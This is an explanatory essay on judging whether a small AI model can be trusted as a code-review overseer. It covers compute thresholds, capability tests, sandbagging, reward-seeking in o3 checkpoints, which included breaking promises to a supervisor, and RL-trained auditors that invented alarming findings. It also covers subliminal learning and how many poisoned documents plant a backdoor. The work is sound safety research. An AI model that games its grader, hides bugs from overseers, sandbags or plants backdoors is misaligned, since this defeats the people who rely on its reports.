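The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, as Puri notes. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

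Neither model in the calculation reaches either compute threshold. The larger one reaches 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the Californian one. The software company's own 400-billion-parameter model, trained on the same amount of text, would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold, the lower of the two, so in practice a model that small will almost never fall under these laws because of its own training compute.

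Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute beside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two columns do not go together very well:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Over the EU line | Over the California line | Capabilities Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 146 |
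| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 148 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 150 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 147 |

Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used less than a third of the compute of the original GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 22 points is a large difference. Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 for about the same score. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for compute and score to correlate in this table.

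In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds, arguing that they only have to serve as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, the calculation takes almost no effort, and outsiders can check it to some extent. A regulator can then spend its limited time on the few models above the threshold and use proper evaluations to decide what their developers must do. The European rule works partly this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

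In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when it is used, which now accounts for much of what a reasoning model can do. California's law allows for some of this by requiring a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

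Lowering the threshold would not easily fix this. Puri simulated harmful campaigns such as voice-cloning fraud and disinformation, and found that ordinary commercial and academic AI work needed more computing power than any of them. The finding concerns the compute people use to run AI workloads, but it illustrates how hard it is to set a compute limit that catches dangerous uses of small models without also catching legitimate ones.

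Heim and Koessler's defence works reasonably well for a regulator who wants to find the most expensive new models, which are still likely to be the first with new abilities. But it doesn't help a company choose an overseer, because a filter that flags models for closer study gives no assurance about the models it doesn't flag. Kimi K2.5 would count as weaker than GPT-4 by that standard.

### How a developer sets a capability limit

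A limit based on ability takes more work than one based on size. The developer first decides which abilities a model would need to cause a given harm. For its safety case on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind chose stealth and situational awareness, and built five tests of the first and eleven of the second. Each ability on the list has to be necessary, because a model that lacks an unnecessary one may still be able to do the harm.

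Choosing abilities for the list is awkward when the model is an overseer. A model must recognise a bug to hide it, but a company can't list that ability, because a reviewer needs it to be useful. The company would have to test for something else, such as whether the model can work out what engineers will do with its report and leave out one finding while reporting the others accurately. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers want some of these abilities, including situational awareness, because they make products more useful. The developer's own improvements therefore tend to bring a model closer to a limit of this kind.

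The tester then elicits the model's ability by fine-tuning it on solved examples of the task, giving it tools, letting it reason at length and trying many different instructions. This effort can affect the result more than the choice of model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type in a security benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

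The developer then sets a threshold below the level at which the ability would become dangerous. The margin has to cover later improvements in elicitation as well as errors in the tests. Suppose the software company considers an overseer dangerous if it can convincingly hide a chosen bug in 50% of its attempts, and sets the threshold at 20%. A jump like GPT-4 Turbo's would take the model past both figures without any retraining. A sensible margin would depend on how much scores on similar tasks have moved, and for some tasks no practical margin would be wide enough unless the original elicitation was very thorough.

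Finally, the developer has to repeat the tests whenever it changes or replaces the overseer. Fine-tuning the overseer on last month's bugs could change what it can do, and so could giving it a memory, a search tool or more time to reason. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google assumed for Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of testing would stay below the danger level. That assumption is less safe the faster models improve. If density doubles every 3.3 months and a company replaces its overseer every six months with the best new model of the same size, each new overseer would be equivalent to a model with about three and a half times as many parameters as the one it replaced.

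These trials take more work than reading a model's size off a download page, but they can also show how many planted bugs the overseer finds, which the company needs to know anyway.

### Whether tests can show that a model is too weak

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that this attempt at elicitation did not work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* therefore concludes that evaluations can set a lower bound on ability but never an upper one. Models can also learn from the material they read while working. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in testing might later learn what it lacked, and a model used as an overseer would have many chances to do so because it reads an enormous amount of other people's code.

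The bound matters less if only people can bring out the hidden ability. To guard against misuse, testers need to be better at elicitation than the likely attackers, which is a difficult but clearly defined requirement. A scheming model is a harder case because it might be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at drawing them out.

A company can narrow this gap for an overseer by keeping the model's instructions, tools and freedom to reason fixed, and testing it with exactly that setup. The company will learn little about what the model could do elsewhere, but it doesn't need to know that to trust the model with this one job.

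Testers usually address the worry about deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, by fine-tuning the model. If it still fails after training on many correct solutions, the failure is more likely to be genuine, because the training discourages holding back. But nobody has correct solutions for abilities beyond the human level or for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Concealing a bug in a code review is well within human ability, so the company could write plenty of examples. Fine-tuning is therefore a more effective check for this job than for the most advanced models, where the worry about sandbagging is also greatest.

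Judging models by size instead makes these problems worse. Someone who says that an 8-billion-parameter model is too weak to scheme is also claiming an upper bound on its ability, but without any attempt to elicit that ability.

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues carried out the most detailed outside review of a real inability case, the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it, using a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the argument and stating it unusually clearly. They then tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a common way to counter an author's bias towards their own conclusion.

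Several of their concerns limit what the case can support. DeepMind had not defined the "severe harm" it was ruling out. It also had not said whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail. A result from a bare model in a test environment may not carry over to a model that can change software used by billions of people.

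The reviewers found weak support for DeepMind's claims about real use, but they judged that the results of both the stealth and situational awareness tests gave moderate support to narrower claims about the tasks that DeepMind designed. However, DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Its premise that only the most skilled humans could do severe harm under normal oversight also rested on what the reviewers called an intuitive analogy with employees.

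DeepMind could fairly answer some of the criticism. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether it had informed one or was only research. They worked from published documents and had limited contact with the company, so some of the missing analysis may exist. They also said that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. Many of the gaps look fixable, since a developer can define the harm, describe the system and its users, and make the tests more like the real work. This would be much easier for a company that uses an overseer for one narrow task than for Google with a general model.

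One objection would remain after those repairs. Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model's behaviour, which don't show what happens inside it, can't on their own give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices want evidence of how the manufacturer designed and built the product, as well as test results. The software company could produce some of that evidence for its own 400-billion-parameter model from its training records, but it would have none for the stranger's download, even after running every test in this section.

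## The case for judging how a model was made

People who favour judging a model by its provenance would count those missing records against the download, however well it did in tests. Someone who tampers with a model can choose a trigger that no tester would think to try. Programmers have faced a version of this problem for more than 40 years.

### A clean program from a corrupt tool

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how he had planted a flaw that nobody could find by reading the program it affected. He did this with a *compiler*, the tool that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs.

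Thompson first altered the compiler so that, whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations to every new compiler it translated. He translated this version once, installed the binary, and deleted both alterations from the source. The source code of both programs was then clean, but every new copy of the login program still accepted his password.

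Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". The same problem could arise for a company that fine-tunes its own overseer. The company could read every line of the training code and every training example, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a corrupt overseer because the base model came with a backdoor or a flawed model wrote the examples.

Programmers can check a compiler for this kind of tampering using a method David A. Wheeler developed in his PhD dissertation, according to a note to an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture. They compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the output should match its existing binary exactly. An attacker could pass this check only by corrupting both compilers in compatible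 ways. Model developers have no equally simple check, because two unrelated training systems will not produce the same parameters even from the same data.

### One model at several stages of training

The best evidence that training history matters at a fixed size comes from OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during a single run of *reinforcement learning* (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Every version of o3 in the comparison had the same number of parameters.

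The researchers wanted to know whether o3 had learned to do what its developer intended or to do whatever it believed the grader would reward, which they call *reward-seeking*. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a case in which they called for different answers. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

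A capable model may recognise a planted hint like that as a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader rewarded and what somebody else wanted. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded one style of code while OpenAI's leaders wanted another, and a second copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies measures how far the model sides with the grader:

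grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it − rate of the same behaviour when the positions are reversed

The first experiments used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers took four versions of o3, all from before any safety training, made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. When the documents put two of those other parties in conflict, the models' preference between the two changed comparatively little from version to version.

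The next test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
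| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A company that tested both versions and let them see that it was scoring honesty might well have chosen the late one, and badly misjudged how it would behave under a different grader. An overseer that adapts to its grader in this way might stay silent about a real bug because it expects a low score for raising alarms.

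The result comes from one training run and does not show how the released o3 behaves after safety training. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the evidence for an increase was mixed. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the later versions had simply absorbed the fake documents better and found that this did not explain the change. In December, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). That could mean reward-seeking depends on the details of training, though Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only reflect poorly tuned fake documents.

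The comparison also doesn't separate training history from ability, because late o3 was probably more capable than early o3. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests. In one of the style experiments, the average gap in the grader's favour was larger after this training, rising from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat on tests probably doesn't add much general ability, so the training itself seems a better explanation for the increase.

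The choice of reward has made a similar difference to small overseers. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. With their first two rewards, it learned to invent alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and devoted half of the training to avoiding false alarms. After this, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and almost never accused a harmless model. A company that knew only that its auditor was a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 couldn't tell which of these rewards it had been trained with.

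### How training adds traits that nobody asked for

None of this requires a developer to reward the bad trait on purpose. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, for selection alone:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

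Here the population is a model's attempts at its tasks. Suppose 20% of them contain some reasoning about the grader, and these score better, so training gives them a weight of 1.2 and the others a weight of 0.95. The average weight is 1, so the share of attempts with this reasoning rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 24% after one round. The share would rise even if the reasoning contributed nothing to the scores, as long as it appeared more often in good attempts than in bad ones.

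*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this in a very small artificial system where the reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. A trait that correlated with quality became more common even though it wasn't rewarded, and a trait that correlated negatively with quality became rarer. When none of the available actions showed a trait, its frequency could not change. This suggests a reason to care about a model's parent, because RL can only amplify what the parent already does at least occasionally.

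Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If a developer spends 10,000 training attempts on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn rewards 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards at most 100 times, but working out what the grader rewards can still earn them in all 10,000 attempts.

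*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gave a similar result: enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare. Neither result shows how much variety is too much for a real model, and developers want varied training because it makes models useful. For now, a company can use the prediction mostly to decide what to ask about a model, namely how much RL it has had and on how many kinds of task.

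The training method also affects whether people can read a model's reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied why reasoning models sometimes write strange or apparently meaningless text before they answer. He proved that reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checkable rewards does not limit how far this language can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, does. In his experiments, the drift appeared when RL taught a kind of reasoning that nobody could get the base model to produce. A company that plans to catch a scheming AI overseer by reading its reasoning therefore has a practical reason to know how the overseer was trained.

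### What a distilled model inherits

A distilled model inherits part of its history from another model, sometimes in ways that are easy to understand. If a large model's code reviews regularly label a certain unsafe piece of code harmless, a small model trained on them will probably repeat the mistake. A careful person could in principle find those reviews and remove them.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can inherit a trait from another model's output even when no reader could filter the trait out. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. The researcher discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tunes a "student"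 model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then picks cats far more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues saw this only when the teacher and student had started from the same base model, or from very closely matched ones. A little algebra shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have parameters θ and let the teacher be a slightly altered copy, θ + d. For a small alteration, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·d, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. One small step of training to imitate the teacher, with squared error as the measure of the difference, moves the student's parameters in the direction Jᵀ(J·d). To see whether this carries the student towards the teacher, take the product of that movement with d:

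d · Jᵀ(J·d) = |J·d|² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so it can't be negative. Imitation therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the outputs are lists of numbers with no connection to the trait. If the student started from other parameters, a different table would replace the first J, and the result would no longer be a square. We can't tell from the algebra how large the movement is, or whether it would show up in the student's behaviour.

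Nief and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher's numbers often doesn't pick up the teacher's preference. They fine-tuned their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The result depended heavily on the size of the addition, called its *rank*. One Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared for every animal they tried. It also mostly disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. With no opening instructions in the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%.

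These results make subliminal learning look much less like a general law of distillation. Nief and colleagues call it an unstable channel, which seems fair for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them, so the finding that LoRA is responsible may not carry over to those models. LoRA is also popular enough that an effect confined to it would still matter to a company fine-tuning an overseer on a small budget.

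Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, asked how many examples such a transfer would take. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to correct users' mistakes and another to agree with them. They then trained "student" copies of the first on between 100 and 8,000 number sequences generated by the second. The change was abrupt: at about 250 sequences, the student agreed with users' false statements about 94% of the time, more than 50 points above its earlier rate, and further examples made little difference. If larger models behave like this, a company couldn't rely on seeing a gradual decline in time to stop. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a program scored the answers by their similarity to reference answers. Such a program can rate sentences that agree and disagree with a claim as similar, so the exact threshold deserves little confidence.

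Suppose the software company distils a small overseer from the large model that writes its code. The two differ in size, so they can't have started from identical parameters, and the overseer probably can't pick up the large model's traits through subliminal learning. The case is less clear if a developer makes the small model by cutting pieces out of the large one, since it keeps some of the original parameters. An overseer that is a fine-tuned copy of the code-writing model would be more at risk, because it shares the whole base model.

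In every case, an overseer can still fail through lack of competence, by making the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the large model wrongly treats an unsafe pattern as fine and writes 100 flawed changes a month as a result. An unrelated overseer that misses 20% of such flaws lets 20 through, while one that has learned the same mistake might let through 90. Both overseers could score the same in a trial if the engineers' planted bugs don't include that pattern. A record of the overseer's parent model would at least give the company a reason to test for errors that the two models share.

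### What a provenance check contains

A full check of how a model was made combines several kinds of record, because each kind covers a different way the model can go wrong.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data records | Which files went into each training step, and in which versions | Whether the files contain anything harmful |
| Parent models | Which models supplied the starting weights or wrote training text | Whether their flaws passed on, and how reliable their own histories are |
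| Signed weights | That a file is identical to the one the signer released | Whether the signer trained the model well, or lost control of the signing key |
| Reproducible training | That the recorded steps really do produce these weights | Whether those steps are safe |
| Access logs | Which accounts read or changed the data, code and weights, and when | What somebody did with a stolen account, or outside the logged systems |

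Signing takes the least work of these. The developer uses a function to turn the file of weights into a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so anyone with the matching public key can tell whether the file is the original. The software company could check its download in minutes. If the developer of the well-known model signed its release, the stranger's altered copy would fail the check. The stranger could add a new signature, but this would only prove which key signed the altered file, not what the alterations were for.

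A developer must do far more to make training reproducible. Another party follows the recorded steps with the recorded data and checks whether the same weights result. A match would be strong evidence that the records are complete and that nobody altered the weights afterwards. An exact match is hard to get because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences build up. A complete rerun also costs about as much as the original training, but a checker could rerun only a short stretch between two saved versions, chosen at random so that the developer can't prepare for it. Even an exact match wouldn't rule out Thompson's problem if both parties used the same corrupt software, and the rerun would reproduce the effects of any poisoned data.

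Access logs cover the time between training steps and after the last one, which other records tend to miss. Their reliability depends on having them kept by people other than those whose access they record, because an engineer who can edit both the weights and the log can delete the evidence of changing the weights.

### Open models and models with only their weights published

Developers may publish very different amounts of material for models they call "open". The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3's training data, code and intermediate versions as well as its weights. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b but not its training data.

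With the weights alone, a company can run, test and fine-tune a model, and confirm that it has the official file. It can also try to inspect the model's internals, though that has its own problems. But it can't find out which texts the model learned from or what the model was like halfway through training. The o3 experiment on reward-seeking compared versions of the model, and it depended on OpenAI's cooperation because only OpenAI had the earlier ones. Anyone can download the versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL, so vigji could attempt the same comparison as a course project.

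A fully open model is easier to check, but that doesn't make it safer. Its training data may include as much junk from the web as any other model's, and publishing the data guarantees only that people can inspect it. A closed developer with strict security might well have a cleaner model, but customers would have to take the developer's word for it.

### When the records are complete and the model is still bad

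Scale is the most obvious difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned from 32 trillion tokens, or roughly 24 trillion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 800,000 years to read them. Automated filters can cover the text, but they remove only what someone has designed them to detect, and an attacker needs to insert only a small number of documents.

Records of the training data remain useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find that a website has been serving poisoned text, a developer with good records can check within hours whether the site is in its training set and which models learned from it, rather than having to guess. The later stages of training also use far less data than the first. An overseer's fine-tuning set might contain 5,000 code reviews, which a few engineers could read in a couple of weeks.

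The o3 result raises a more serious objection. OpenAI ran the training itself and had the earlier versions, but still needed an elaborate experiment to discover how heavily the late version's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. No entry in a training record would have stated that the model had learned to please the grader, so a company that trusted the model because it had a complete training history would have made a mistake.

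The best reply is that a model's history is more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them. The record would have shown a long RL run with automatic graders, and anyone who knew the research could have looked for reward-seeking. The testers could then compare the late version with the earlier ones. This reply concedes a good deal to people who prefer to judge models by testing them, though the tests here concern a model's inclinations as much as its abilities. History also affects how much a test result should reassure the company, much as size did in the inability argument. A clean result on the stranger's download should reassure it less than the same result on a model with good records.

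Finally, few outsiders can check what a closed developer says about its model. A document listing data sources and security measures is only a claim until someone independent has seen the evidence for it. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this evidence private, including copyright, customers' data and competition. They could let an auditor examine the records under a confidentiality agreement, as companies do with their accounts, but then the customer has to trust the auditor. The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is clean. Even with provenance checks, a customer still has to trust some people, but the checks reduce their number and make it harder for them to lie without leaving a trace.

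A company has the most control over an overseer's history when it trains the overseer itself, and size matters here. Training a dense model with 8 billion parameters takes about a fiftieth of the compute needed to train one with 400 billion on the same data. Many more organisations could afford to train the small model from scratch, rerun parts of the training to check it, and keep every intermediate version. But the small model might not perform well enough for them. The usual way to make it much better is to distil a stronger model into it, which would put somebody else's model back into its history.

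## Whether small models are harder to backdoor or easier to clean

A company that trains its own small overseer from scratch will still get most of its training text from the web, where anyone can publish. Small models would have an advantage here if planted text were less likely to affect them, or if later training removed its effects more thoroughly. A low parameter count would then be some reason to trust a model even if nobody had read its training data.

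### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to think of poisoning mainly in terms of its share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and let a simulated attacker control 0.1% of the text. Three of the four kinds of poison still had an effect after the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. One made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third made it favour one product or false claim over another. The fourth, meant to switch off safety training, did not persist.

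Developers usually train larger models on more text, so if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, they would have to write more text as models grew. For example, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text to put on the web unnoticed. By that reasoning, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead of their share. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random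 points in the text. They ran each combination of size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the results, roughly how unpredictable each token is. Text is visibly damaged once perplexity rises by 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

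The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is:

- for the smallest model, 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%
- for the largest model, 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of almost 22, and the attack still worked. If success had depended on that share, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents.

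The smallest model was slightly less affected by 250 poisoned documents. In the charts Anthropic published with its summary of the work, that model's perplexity rose last and ended about 240 higher, against 400 or more for the other three sizes. With 500 documents this difference disappeared, and perplexity rose slightly more in the two smaller models than in the two larger ones. Most likely, 250 documents is close to the minimum needed for the attack to work, where small differences between runs show up most.

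### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning matters more for the software company's download, because the stranger who posted it could have fine-tuned it on anything. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came with them. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones. They fitted an equation to the results, in which n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones:

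attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Setting the success rate to 80% gives β ≈ 30 for 1,000 examples and β ≈ 34 for 100,000, so the attacker needs about four more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other equations could fit these runs about as well, so the exact figures should be given little weight, but in any equation that fits, β must stay nearly constant as the dataset grows.

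The results were much the same for a backdoor that switched GPT-3.5-turbo's answers from English to German. It passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, made a much bigger difference, and the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 across the learning rates tested. A buyer can look up a model's size but will rarely find out what learning rate somebody used to alter it.

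The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor meant to make the model secretly misuse its tools. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a training run. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number stays nearly the same as the clean data grows, and the figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor.

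### Why the number can matter more than the share

Clean text can dilute a backdoor only if it teaches the model something that conflicts with the backdoor. When the trigger is a rare phrase, clean text contains almost no examples of how to respond to it normally.

A toy calculation makes the point more precise. Suppose that each poisoned document strengthens the link between trigger and behaviour by an amount a, and that each clean document weakens the existing link by a small fraction b. If P poisoned documents are spread evenly among N clean ones, then at the end of training:

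strength of the link = (a × P) ÷ (b × N) × (1 − e^(−b × N))

When b × N is much smaller than 1, this is about a × P, and only the number of poisoned documents matters. When b × N is much larger than 1, it is about (a ÷ b) × (P ÷ N), and only their share matters. Real training is far more complicated, but the formula shows why both views of poisoning could be right in different cases. The value of b should be close to zero for a rare trigger. It should be higher for a planted belief about a common subject, such as which of two aircraft makers is better, because clean text often discusses that subject.

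Another possible explanation is that two effects cancelled out. Larger models saw more clean text, which might have diluted the poison, but they also tend to learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues raised size and data together in their main comparison, so it can't rule this out. Their other runs make it less likely. At both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, the gibberish began after about the same number of poisoned documents whether the model had half, all or twice the usual text. The fine-tuning runs kept the model fixed while the data grew a hundredfold. If dilution is this weak, the flat result across sizes also suggests that the larger models did not learn this particular backdoor from noticeably fewer documents.

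The share of poisoned examples can still matter in some settings. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 examples, varying the proportion that were poisoned. The backdoor worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and not at all when all of them were. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could make the attack stronger. A plausible reason is that the model needs examples of ordinary behaviour without the trigger to learn that the trigger makes a difference. A company that checks a suspicious dataset by training on that dataset alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

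Being smaller or larger gave models of up to 13 billion parameters no protection against simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues also argue that poisoning gets easier as models scale up, because a bigger dataset gives attackers more places to plant the same few documents. However, this argument depends on the size of the dataset, and small models are no longer always trained on small datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, was trained on more than 120 times as many tokens as the 13-billion-parameter model in this experiment.

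Size does seem to affect how much poison damages a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted much larger shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (share of poison)^a

Both C and the exponent a rose with model size. A larger model therefore suffers proportionally more damage when the poisoned share is high enough, but the damage also shrinks faster as that share falls. Halder and colleagues measured the loss of overall quality and did not test whether any backdoor worked. A good backdoor barely affects ordinary performance, so an attacker would try to avoid this kind of damage.

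### A harder behaviour, where larger models did worse

Making a model write gibberish is about the simplest backdoor an attacker could plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous one, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, so the amount and share of poisoned text were the same at every size. They then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent.

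The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt, because a real attacker could usually try many times. The table shows the average of three training runs, with the range in brackets. An "ordinary" trigger is text that could appear in a user's own request, and a "rare" one is text an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, any single attempt | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts |
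| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% |

This is the best recent evidence that small models are safer from poisoning. The trend is steep, and the researchers saw no sign of it levelling off. They suspect that larger models are more likely to retain a rarely seen association through later training. The poisoned models also scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so a company that judged them by those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

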